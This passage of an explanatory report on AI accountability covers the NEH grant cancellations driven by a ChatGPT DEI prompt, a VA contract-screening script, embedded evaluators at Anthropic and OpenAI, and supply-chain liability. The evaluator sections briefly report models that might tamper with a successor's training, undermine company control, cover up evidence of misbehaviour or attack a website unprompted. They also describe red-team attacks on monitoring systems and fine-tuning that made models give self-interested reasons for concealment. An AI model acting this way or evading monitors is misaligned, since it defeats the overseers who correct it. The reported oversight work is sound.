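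When someone challenges an American agency's decision, the agency normally has to give the court the material it considered. The government handed over 27 documents, all produced by the NEH. None showed who had chosen the grants, by what criteria or with what software. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and allowed discovery, which lets one side demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT. McMahon found that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete and had not searched for the rest in good faith.

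The documents contained the prompt, but witnesses explained in their testimony how DOGE had used it. Fox admitted under oath that he had done nothing to prevent ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI from discriminating by race. In March 2025 he had written to McDonald that there was "pressure from the top", and Cavanaugh testified that this had been a tactic to speed things up. When shown some of the rationales, McDonald agreed that they did not make sense. In Bovens's terms, this was the first time a forum could question the actors.

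In February 2026 the judge complained that a "piddling" discovery dispute over privileged material was slowing the case, according to Law360's running case page, *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2025). On 6 March the plaintiffs asked for judgment based on the depositions and records, according to the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026). They also posted videos of the depositions on YouTube, and the videos spread widely. Techdirt reported that the government told the court the videos had led to harassment and death threats, and that the judge ordered the plaintiffs to claw the videos back.

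The plaintiffs were somewhat lucky that the prompt survived. Fox had kept it in his spreadsheet, next to the descriptions and the answers. If he had used a chat window and saved only "Yes" or "No", the plaintiffs might have had to look for the wording in his chat history, if he still had it. A duty to keep such records, like the one California imposes on police who draft reports with AI, would have made the plaintiffs less dependent on luck.

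Other evidence did disappear. McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and the scholarly associations asked the court to penalise the government for the loss. McMahon refused because the plaintiffs had won without the messages, so the loss had not harmed their case, and because they had not proved that anyone meant to keep evidence from them. That seems fair on these facts, but plaintiffs with less other evidence would need such messages more and would find it hard to prove what they had lost.

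### Three grounds for the ruling

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three separate grounds. The case is called *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* in her opinion, but the appeal is under McDonald's name.

One ground was that DOGE had no power to cancel the grants. Congress gave authority over NEH funding to the agency's chair, who must hear the council's advice before awarding a grant, and no statute gives DOGE any such authority. The government replied that DOGE had only advised and that McDonald had made the decisions, but the emails showed the opposite. The government had also told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was purely advisory. This ground did not depend on the use of AI and would have applied equally if Fox had reviewed the list by hand.

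The judge also found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A government can choose its own message, and Congress can decline to fund an activity, but the NEH pays scholars to express their own views, and its grant terms require a disclaimer to that effect. Once a programme funds private speech, officials may not withdraw the money because they dislike a viewpoint. The government cited a case in which the Supreme Court had upheld a ban on using family-planning funds for programmes that included abortion. Congress had written that restriction itself, whereas it had told the NEH to support work that reflects the country's diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. DOGE was therefore penalising subjects that Congress had told the agency to fund.

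McMahon used the prompt itself as evidence on this point, reasoning that asking whether a grant relates "at all" to DEI could only serve to find views the government wanted to suppress. She also held that cancelling grants for being "Biden Grants" punished people for a perceived political association.

The third ground was the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. When the government classifies by race, it needs a compelling reason and must go no further than that reason requires. ChatGPT's rationales showed that it had marked hundreds of projects solely because they concerned a particular race, sex or other protected group. Asked why the film about the Colfax Massacre counted as DEI, Fox said, "It's focused on a singular race." The government argued that it had not classified by protected characteristics and therefore needed only a rational basis. McMahon found that the cancellations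 would fail even that easier test, because the race of the people in a history book does not show whether the book has merit or wastes money.

An appeals court could disagree with parts of this ruling. "Related to DEI" could describe a subject rather than an opinion, since historians with very different politics can write about the Colfax Massacre. But McMahon reasoned that DEI is itself a viewpoint and that officials may not punish a viewpoint even if they are wrong about who holds it. The classification also concerned the people a project studied, who were not necessarily of the same race or sex as the person who lost the grant. The lack of authority is probably harder for the government to overcome, because it doesn't depend on what the prompt meant.

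### Blaming ChatGPT

The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon strongly rejected this argument. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and set the criterion, and Fox had pasted the answers word for word into the lists he used to select grants. He called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could identify any grant he had kept because he disagreed with a "Yes".

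She concluded that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She compared this to how courts already hold lawyers responsible for filing briefs with citations that a chatbot invented.

This clearly answers who the actor is, but the facts made the question easy. Fox passed on ChatGPT's answers and defended several of them under oath, so the government would have struggled to disown them under almost any rule. A case would be harder if an official read ten sources, one of them a chatbot's summary, and then refused a grant for reasons written in her own words. The refusal would clearly be hers, but the plaintiff would have to show that a biased summary had influenced it, and there might not be a spreadsheet like Fox's.

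The ruling also leaves open whether a yes-or-no question about a short description is an acceptable way for an agency to make a decision. American agencies must normally give a reasoned explanation for what they do, and a court can overturn a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". The plaintiffs' claim under that rule would have been the natural way to test the method, but McMahon did not decide it, because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear it and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds.

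The judge did not need to measure ChatGPT's accuracy, for the same reason. She gave many examples of absurd answers, but held that a wrong label was as unlawful as a correct one, since DOGE cancelled the grant either way. Her opinion does not identify which version of the model Fox used. If an agency instead asked a chatbot a lawful question, such as whether a recipient had missed a reporting deadline, the error rate would be central, and this ruling offers very little guidance on how high it could be.

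### What the grant recipients got back

The court declared the cancellations void. It ordered the government to withdraw the letters and notify everyone affected. It also barred the government from committing the money to other purposes on the basis of the cancellations, and from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. The Authors Guild called this a complete victory that reinstated every cancelled grant.

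McMahon stated that nothing in the order requires the immediate payment of grant funds or settles anyone's contractual right to money. Recipients who want to enforce payment may have to bring a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. The August 2025 injunction had kept the money from being spent elsewhere, but recipients still had not received it when she ruled nine months later.

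By then, some of the time the grants were meant to fund had passed. Benjamin Holtzman, a historian writing about resistance to white supremacist groups, had a grant period that ended in August 2025. He said the grant's terms had barred him from teaching, which left him without other income. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who was writing about a temple theft and the international trade in antiquities, had a grant for a year of full-time work from May 2025, and that year ended one week before the ruling.

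The Constitutional Accountability Center says the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit is considering the equal protection question. The ruling imposed no personal penalties on the officials, and ACLS, one of the associations that sued, says McDonald has since been nominated to chair the NEH.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

DOGE used a language model in a similar way on contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans, but the public learned of those instructions much sooner. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who joined DOGE in March 2025, wrote a script that asked a general-purpose model which contracts were "munchable", meaning that the department could do without them. ProPublica, the newsroom that audited COMPAS, obtained the code and prompts from a source. In June 2025 it published the prompts and a detailed analysis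 based on interviews with Lavingia and experts in AI and government purchasing.

Lavingia had at least tried to explain his criterion in his prompts, which instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and mark those several steps removed from it. But the script supplied only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, so it could omit most of a long document. The model also generated false contract values, listing around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. Experts objected that an off-the-shelf model had too little information about how the VA works to determine which services the department needed.

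The script marked more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. It could not establish how much the script had influenced those decisions.

Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply follow its output. He had expected other people to check the list before the department made final decisions. The department's press secretary defended the review as a "commonsense precedent". Human checking may have caught many of the errors, since the department had cancelled far fewer contracts in total than the script had marked. But reporters could not make officials disclose which recommendations they had rejected. Fox's "intermediary step" was a similar claim, and it was discredited only when lawyers could question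 him under oath and compare his answers with the spreadsheets.

Within three months, the journalists had a good account of the VA script, including an unusually candid explanation from its author, but they could not restore any contracts. The court in the NEH case did void 1,400 decisions, but only after more than a year.

### A decision rule in plain language

The NEH case is easier to judge under existing law than most cases of automated decision-making. The Hague District Court had to judge SyRI without seeing its risk model, and COMPAS's formula was a trade secret. Fox's question was one line long, and a judge can understand it without an expert. Its wording also made its purpose clear, which a formula with 137 inputs might not have done. And because Fox wrote the question and DOGE acted on the answers, nobody had to work out how responsibility was divided between an agency, a software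 vendor and the company that trained the model.

The uniform procedure also helped the plaintiffs, because a court can decide many people's claims together in a class action only if they share a question that has one answer. The government objected that someone would have to check whether each funded project really was about DEI. McMahon answered that the legality of the process didn't depend on this, and certified the class. Fox had treated the grants consistently enough to satisfy part of what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, which let one ruling cover almost everybody the cancellations had harmed.

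Still, the prompt did not fully specify the rule. The model had to interpret "DEI", as it did the benefits office's "did not cooperate", and nobody could have predicted from the question that it would include Roman law or the Boston Pops. The court could ignore this gap because the criterion was unlawful however ChatGPT interpreted it. If the criterion had been lawful but vague, the judges would also have had to examine the answers, and perhaps rerun the prompt on a model that the provider might have retired by then.

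The delay was the more serious failure. The judgment came 13 months after the letters, about as long as many of the grants were meant to last, and for most of that time the plaintiffs did not have the prompt. Much of the delay was avoidable, since Fox already had a spreadsheet with the question, the description and the answer for each project. If every letter had included the project's row, the director of the Albany restoration could have learned in April 2025 that work on a house built by Dutch colonists had been classified as too closely related to DEI, and gone to court immediately.

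## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic in 2026

Judge McMahon could rule on the cancelled grants without knowing how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT. But a regulator may also want to know whether a new model deceives its testers, or whether a company's public account of the risks matches its private one, and only people with access to the company's models and records can find out. In 2026 Anthropic, and later OpenAI, agreed to let small teams of outside evaluators work on their premises.

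### Auditing the company, the model and the application

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, proposed three types of audit. A governance audit examines the provider, including its procedures and who is responsible for what. A model audit, done after initial training but before release, tests what the model can and can't do. An application audit examines a product built on the model and continues while people use it.

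Draft One, Axon's tool for police reports, for example, uses a variant of ChatGPT. A governance audit of OpenAI could establish whether the company tests each new version and whether anyone has the power to stop a release, but not how often police reports are wrong. A model audit could measure how often the model adds details that aren't in a transcript, but it would not cover Axon's instructions, which may make the problem better or worse. An application audit could test the finished product, instructions included, on body-camera recordings. If it found invented admissions, the auditor might be unable to trace them to anything OpenAI did in training.

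Mökander and colleagues therefore want each audit to draw on the results of the others. If the model audit found that the model often confuses speakers, Axon's auditor would know to test for that first.

Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) argue in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* that application audits are not enough, even though harm depends on use. Providers still have to take precautions at the stages they control, such as the choice of training data. This is convincing, since a police department using a model can't inspect its training data. They also concede that no audit can guarantee that a system is ethical in general, because people legitimately disagree about what counts as harm.

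A bigger weakness of the model audit is its timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that companies use their models internally long before release, and that some of the most serious risks may arise then. A misaligned model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. Much also depends on the company's own monitoring, which a test of the finished model doesn't cover. Apollo recommends placing outside evaluators inside the companies. It has an interest in this remedy because it tests models for deception itself, but its argument still seems sound.

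In both works, Mökander and colleagues deliberately left open who should do the audits and how to ensure that audits lead to action. The arrangements of 2026 are a partial answer to the first question.

### METR's access to Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He cited the banking industry, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

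On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun bringing in outside evaluators, starting with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. METR publishes its own findings, and Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto them. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

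Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so the evaluators read the material and give the public their conclusions. In Kroll and colleagues' visa lottery, the oversight body would have a similar role, opening the sealed code in private. That body could compare the code with a statute, whereas METR has to rely mostly on Anthropic's policies and its own judgement.

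Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic apart from free use of the models, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm it named as another embedded evaluator in September, although it says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also sells help with using AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading provider.

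### What METR found, and what it could publish

METR assessed from inside Anthropic how much AI was speeding up the development of more AI, and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A company whose models help build their successors may have less time to understand each model before the next arrives.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that most of this took place before the October announcement and that METR did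 not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The assessment therefore did not fully test the access Anthropic has promised.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

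Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which includes nearly everything an evaluator goes inside a company to see, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is plausible, since evidence of how AI accelerates research may also help others do it. But Anthropic could give the same reason for removing evidence that embarrasses it, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

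METR was able to disclose that the redactions mattered, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions had removed almost nothing important to METR's conclusions in an earlier pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The change is a concern because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence in November had several plausible interpretations. Another researcher could use the data from ProPublica's COMPAS audit to find a mistake in its two-year cut-off, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check METR's reading of the redacted evidence in this way.

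The second publication of that day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), makes a better case for inside access. Anthropic had published the risk report in August. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, which were worded differently. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR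 calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it is hard to call it false. But it gave readers a more definite answer than the company had, on a figure that mattered for Anthropic's own threshold. Someone had to read both versions and be free to say that they differed, because no test of the finished model would have revealed the difference.

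METR had been harsher about the previous report, the February edition. In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected to an internal survey that Anthropic had relied on, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR also reviewed an updated draft and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

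### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. The non-profit Transluce also writes, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

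| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people; Anthropic has promised ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Initially selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and their records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
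| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing about models it uses only internally |
| Can the evaluator say that limits affected its findings? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation of one such limit, which is that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This rule protects the company from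 careless claims by staff, but the public may learn little from an employee who knows of a problem that left no written record.

Transluce is barred from discussing internal models, which also removes much of the reason for embedding it at OpenAI. Apollo's main argument for embedded evaluators was the risk from internal use of models, and Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI has not released. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than management will read them.

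METR's task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In Bovens's terms, that arrangement serves learning more than it serves any outside forum.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI appears to be retreating from Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, which signed the accord in September, says the signatories pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". That phrase is broad enough to cover both METR's desks at Anthropic and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI.

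Anthropic wrote in September that no standards existed yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Suitable auditors may also be scarce, since METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Conduct that nobody requested

Evaluators can also investigate actions a model took without being asked. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents, such as one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problems arose much earlier in development. In July 2026, METR set out the questions an outside investigation of such an incident should answer, the access it might need, and how to share the findings.

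Evaluators can also check beforehand whether a company would notice such conduct. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and METR reported several new weaknesses in March. A similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, also found weaknesses. METR also warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record their actions as critical for security.

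An investigator who has the model could also replay an incident with one detail changed, much as in a correspondence audit. If a model had attacked a website, for example, the investigator could tell it in the replay that the website was real, to see whether it had mistaken the site for part of an exercise. No court can do this with a human witness. The lawyers in the humanities case could question Justin Fox about March 2025, but they could not rerun his decisions with a definition of DEI to see whether he chose the same grants. However, a replay would measure how often a model does something in given circumstances, not why it did so on one particular day, and the model might not believe what the investigator told it.

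Whether it makes sense to treat the model itself as an actor is a separate question. Training is part of the provider's own conduct, and an investigator would need records that only the provider holds to learn what in the training led to an incident. A team with METR's access is better placed to ask for those records than an outside laboratory that receives only the finished model.

### Findings without penalties

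METR's arrangement with Anthropic has most of Bovens's seven elements of accountability. Anthropic explains itself in its risk reports. METR can question the staff, compare their answers with internal data, and publish its judgement. The obligation rests on a promise, which is enough because Bovens accepts informal duties.

The weak element is consequences, since METR can't fine Anthropic, stop a training run or delay a release. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

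He wrote this in September, and METR's publications since then count somewhat against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have pointed out how the public report differed from the private one. The objection about authority still stands, because Anthropic could end METR's access and would mainly risk bad publicity, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their questions.

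An evaluator's findings could still lead a more powerful body to act, as in Bovens's example of the audit office. At OpenAI that body could be the Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. Mowshowitz noted at the time, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the trust could have requested an external review of the August risk report but had not.

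The planned revision of the February report suggests that METR's criticism can have some effect without such a body, but having to correct a document is a mild consequence.

### What the customers' instructions contain

None of these evaluators would have helped the historians who lost their grants. A team at OpenAI in March 2025 could have read every training record and safety policy without coming across Fox's question about DEI. OpenAI might have logged the question, but six people can't read the instructions of millions of customers, and few customers would want them to. An application audit has to start with the deployer, which knows what it asked the model to do and how it used the answer.

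Embedded evaluators could still settle some questions that deployers' auditors have been unable to answer. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had replaced GPT-4.1 without announcing it or only changed how it ran, and readers of Grok's published prompt could not tell whether it was the one in use. Someone with access to a provider's systems could probably answer either question in an afternoon. The agreements announced so far concentrate on dangerous behaviour by the most advanced models, and none lists such checks among its stated aims. For an employer whose bias audit depends on the model staying the same, a short public statement from METR that a version had not changed might be more useful than an estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is progressing.

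## What should be held to account: the use, the supply chain or the model?

Anthropic's outside evaluators examine a company that makes models, while the judge in the humanities grants case examined officials who used one. Scholars disagree about where accountability should start. Some want the law to focus on what people use a model for, while others want it to follow the chain of firms behind each answer. A smaller group treats the model itself as something that can give an account.

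### Regulating the use

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue for regulating uses. They start by explaining why older systems were easy to evaluate. A developer who builds software to predict loan defaults can set aside some past loan records and test the finished system on them. The evaluation is targeted, because everyone knows what the system should predict. It is well scoped, because the system will only receive loan applications, and it is reproducible, because a second evaluator with the same data and measures should get the same result.

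General-purpose models are hard to evaluate because their basic training teaches them to predict missing words, which is not the job any customer wants done. Evaluators therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that are little like people's work. They can't test every input a model might receive. Further training or a different prompt can also change a model's behaviour considerably, so two evaluators who think they are testing the same task may disagree.

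Lawmakers have a similar problem with general-purpose models. Hiring, credit and tenant-screening software raise much the same worries about fairness and explanation, so one law can cover them all. A model that also writes children's stories and computer code raises different worries in each use. The features these uses share are mostly technical, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it, which are easy to measure but are weak indicators of harm. A threshold for computing power could exclude a misinformation bot that needed little of it and include a harmless climate model.

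Rules that target a technique also encourage evasion. The European Union regulated crops altered with one genetic method, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators generally target applications and their consequences. They would allow rules based on technical features only if a rule about use is impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Help with biological weapons might qualify, since penalties after a pandemic would come too late. They also want regulators to look at every step a harm depends on. Besides advice, someone making such a weapon needs materials and a laboratory, and existing controls on those may still work.

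The grants case supports this view. Judge McMahon ruled on what officials did with ChatGPT's answers and did not need to know which version they had used. Specifying the use also restores much of what evaluators lose with a general-purpose model. Researchers could test language models on the Broward County defendants because they had one question, one population and recorded outcomes. Wang and colleagues say their points still apply to a general-purpose model after further training for a prediction task. That seems too pessimistic about testing a finished product, which has a target and a scope. However, the provider can still make the results hard to reproduce by changing the model.

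A law about uses mainly binds the deployer, but an employer in New York can't stop Google from sending the employer's requests to a newer model. Such a law is even harder to apply to Grok, which praised Hitler in conversation, because conversation isn't really an application with its own regulator. Wang and colleagues agree that providers should not escape responsibility, since they control their models and a few of them have great market power. But courts usually limit liability to harms that a company could foresee, and they don't hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by phone.

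### Many hands and the accountability horizon

The problem of many hands is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computer systems in 1996, when the contributors mostly worked for one organisation or for a vendor that had assembled other people's parts into a product. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that the problem has changed because firms now sell many components as online services and keep control of them after the sale. For example, a university may buy exam-monitoring software that relies on Amazon's face recognition. If the recognition works badly for some students, the university inherits the fault but cannot inspect or repair it.

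Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a party can't see. A firm generally knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but may be unable to find out about anyone further away. This undermines the risk assessments that many AI laws rely on. A proper assessment requires the provider's knowledge of how it made the model and the deployer's knowledge of how people use it, so in many cases nobody can do the assessment reliably. Contracts make this worse, because large providers offer most customers standard terms that disclaim liability and let the provider change or withdraw the service at will.

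Cobbe and colleagues favour allocating accountability by what each firm actually controls. The EU's highest court has done something similar in data protection law, where the facts outweigh the roles a contract assigns. Cobbe and colleagues criticised the proposed EU AI Act because a customer who put a system to a new purpose could take on legal duties over how someone else had trained it, which the customer had no way of fulfilling. According to Wang and colleagues, the final law still turns a deployer who changes a system's purpose into a provider.

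Seeing further along the supply chain is difficult. Providers could ask customers what they intend to do, as banks must, but Cobbe and colleagues concede that this may reveal only another step or two.

Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, are more hopeful. They want each firm to document and guarantee its contribution, independent auditors to check the claims, and the next firm in the supply chain to rely on those claims by contract. They also want continuous monitoring of outcomes, because many failures appear only after release. End users would bear some accountability too, because they can get around a system's safeguards.

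In one hypothetical example, an agency buys a system for finding security threats in public messages and gradually starts monitoring the whole population. Analysts also discover prompts that make the model guess people's political affiliations. The platform that connects the agency to the model might notice the unusual traffic, and the provider might already have documented the weakness. That knowledge would help only if the platform had a good reason to report a paying customer.

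Components can also interact in ways that separate tests miss, as *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) illustrates with a hypothetical case. An employee tells a company's support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the company files a formal report about a passing moment of stress. As with separate audits of OpenAI's model and Draft One, testing the model alone would miss the problem, and testing the whole chatbot might not reveal its cause.

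### A provider, a vendor, a hospital and a nurse

Suppose nurses at a hospital receive an AI summary of each patient's notes at the start of a shift. A software vendor built the tool on a provider's model and instructed the model to be brief and leave out resolved problems. One patient's notes say that his swallowing has improved but that he may still drink only thickened fluids. For months the model kept such details. After an update, it treats the swallowing problem as resolved and omits it. A nurse gives him a glass of water, some of it enters his lungs, and he develops pneumonia.

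*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, lists the records each kind of party can use to account for its part. The last column of the table below follows that list.

| Party | What it knows | What it can change | Records it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | How it trained and tested the model, and when it changed it | The model, the notice it gives, and how long the old version stays available | Test results and model documentation |
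| Vendor | The instruction, and complaints from its customers | The instruction, and the model version if the provider offers a choice | Logs and the reasons for its design |
| Hospital | Staffing, accidents, and how nurses use the summaries | Workloads, checking rules, the contract, and whether to use the tool at all | Policies, assigned roles and audit trails |
| Nurse | The patient, and the full notes if she has time to open them | What she does for this patient | Sign-off and review records |

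Nobody has done anything obviously wrong. The update may even have made the model better at following instructions. The nurse is the easiest to blame, because she gave the patient the water and may have signed to confirm she had read the notes. Percy and d'Avila Garcez describe a therapist in a similar position, who has to take over from several chatbots whenever one produces a worrying answer. The therapist is responsible when something goes wrong but has little power to prevent it.

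If the nurse has 20 minutes to take over eight patients, the hospital has in effect decided that she will rely on the summaries. A rule telling her to check them would change little unless she also got more time. Chaturvedi and colleagues found the same gap in the literature, where researchers often call for human oversight without stating who should review what, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule the system.

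A law that regulates uses would start with the hospital, which is sensible because the hospital can stop using the tool immediately. But the hospital may not know that the model has changed, and a single accident looks like a nurse's mistake. A vendor with 50 hospitals could spot a pattern if it received the accident reports. The provider could then run the old and new models on the same notes, if it had kept the old one. It would therefore be reasonable to require the provider to announce changes, the vendor to repeat its tests after each change, and the hospital to report accidents and give nurses time to check for the most dangerous omissions.

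The patient should not have to wait for an investigation to divide the blame. Wang and colleagues note that under product liability an injured person can claim against every firm that sold the product, and the firms then settle who pays. This could work well here if courts treated the tool as a product. However, a component supplier is generally liable only if the component is defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. The fault here comes from an instruction combined with an update, so the vendor and the provider could each blame the other, and the court would have to examine the whole history.

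### The model as a stand-in for the actor

If nobody in the supply chain can explain an answer, a forum could ask the model. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the model as a "proxy actor", so that when it gives reasons for a choice, a forum can examine them and trace them back to the people who trained and instructed it. The paper doesn't claim that a model is a legal or moral person.

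They tested this on three fairly small open models, LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B. They took rules of thumb about fairness and cheating from a public collection based partly on Reddit discussions, and had GPT-5 mini write opposite rules. They trained one version of each model on the original rules and another on the opposites, and left a third version unchanged.

Each version faced 100 dilemmas in which it had to reveal or conceal something and give a reason. In half of them, a personal assistant discovers a secret the user is hiding from a partner. In the others, an administrator finds that an unqualified person was chosen through favouritism. The researchers ran the dilemmas without a system prompt, with one promoting honesty and fairness, and with one promoting the opposite. Two of the researchers then classified the reasons in a sample of 180 answers per model, without knowing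 which version had produced them.

With no system prompt, the unchanged LLaMA cited moral principles in 40% of its answers and safety rules or professional limits in another 40%. After training on the opposite rules, it cited self-interest, such as protecting a reputation, in 85%. With the honesty prompt, every version of LLaMA cited moral principles in every answer. With the contrary prompt, even the unchanged version cited self-interest in 85% of its answers. Each percentage is based on only 20 answers, so the large shifts are more reliable than the exact figures.

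The results for the other models were less clear-cut. Without a system prompt, Pixtral cited self-interest in about 65% of its answers after the opposite training, but many of its answers were incoherent. Qwen was more resistant and still gave moral reasons in about 70% of its answers.

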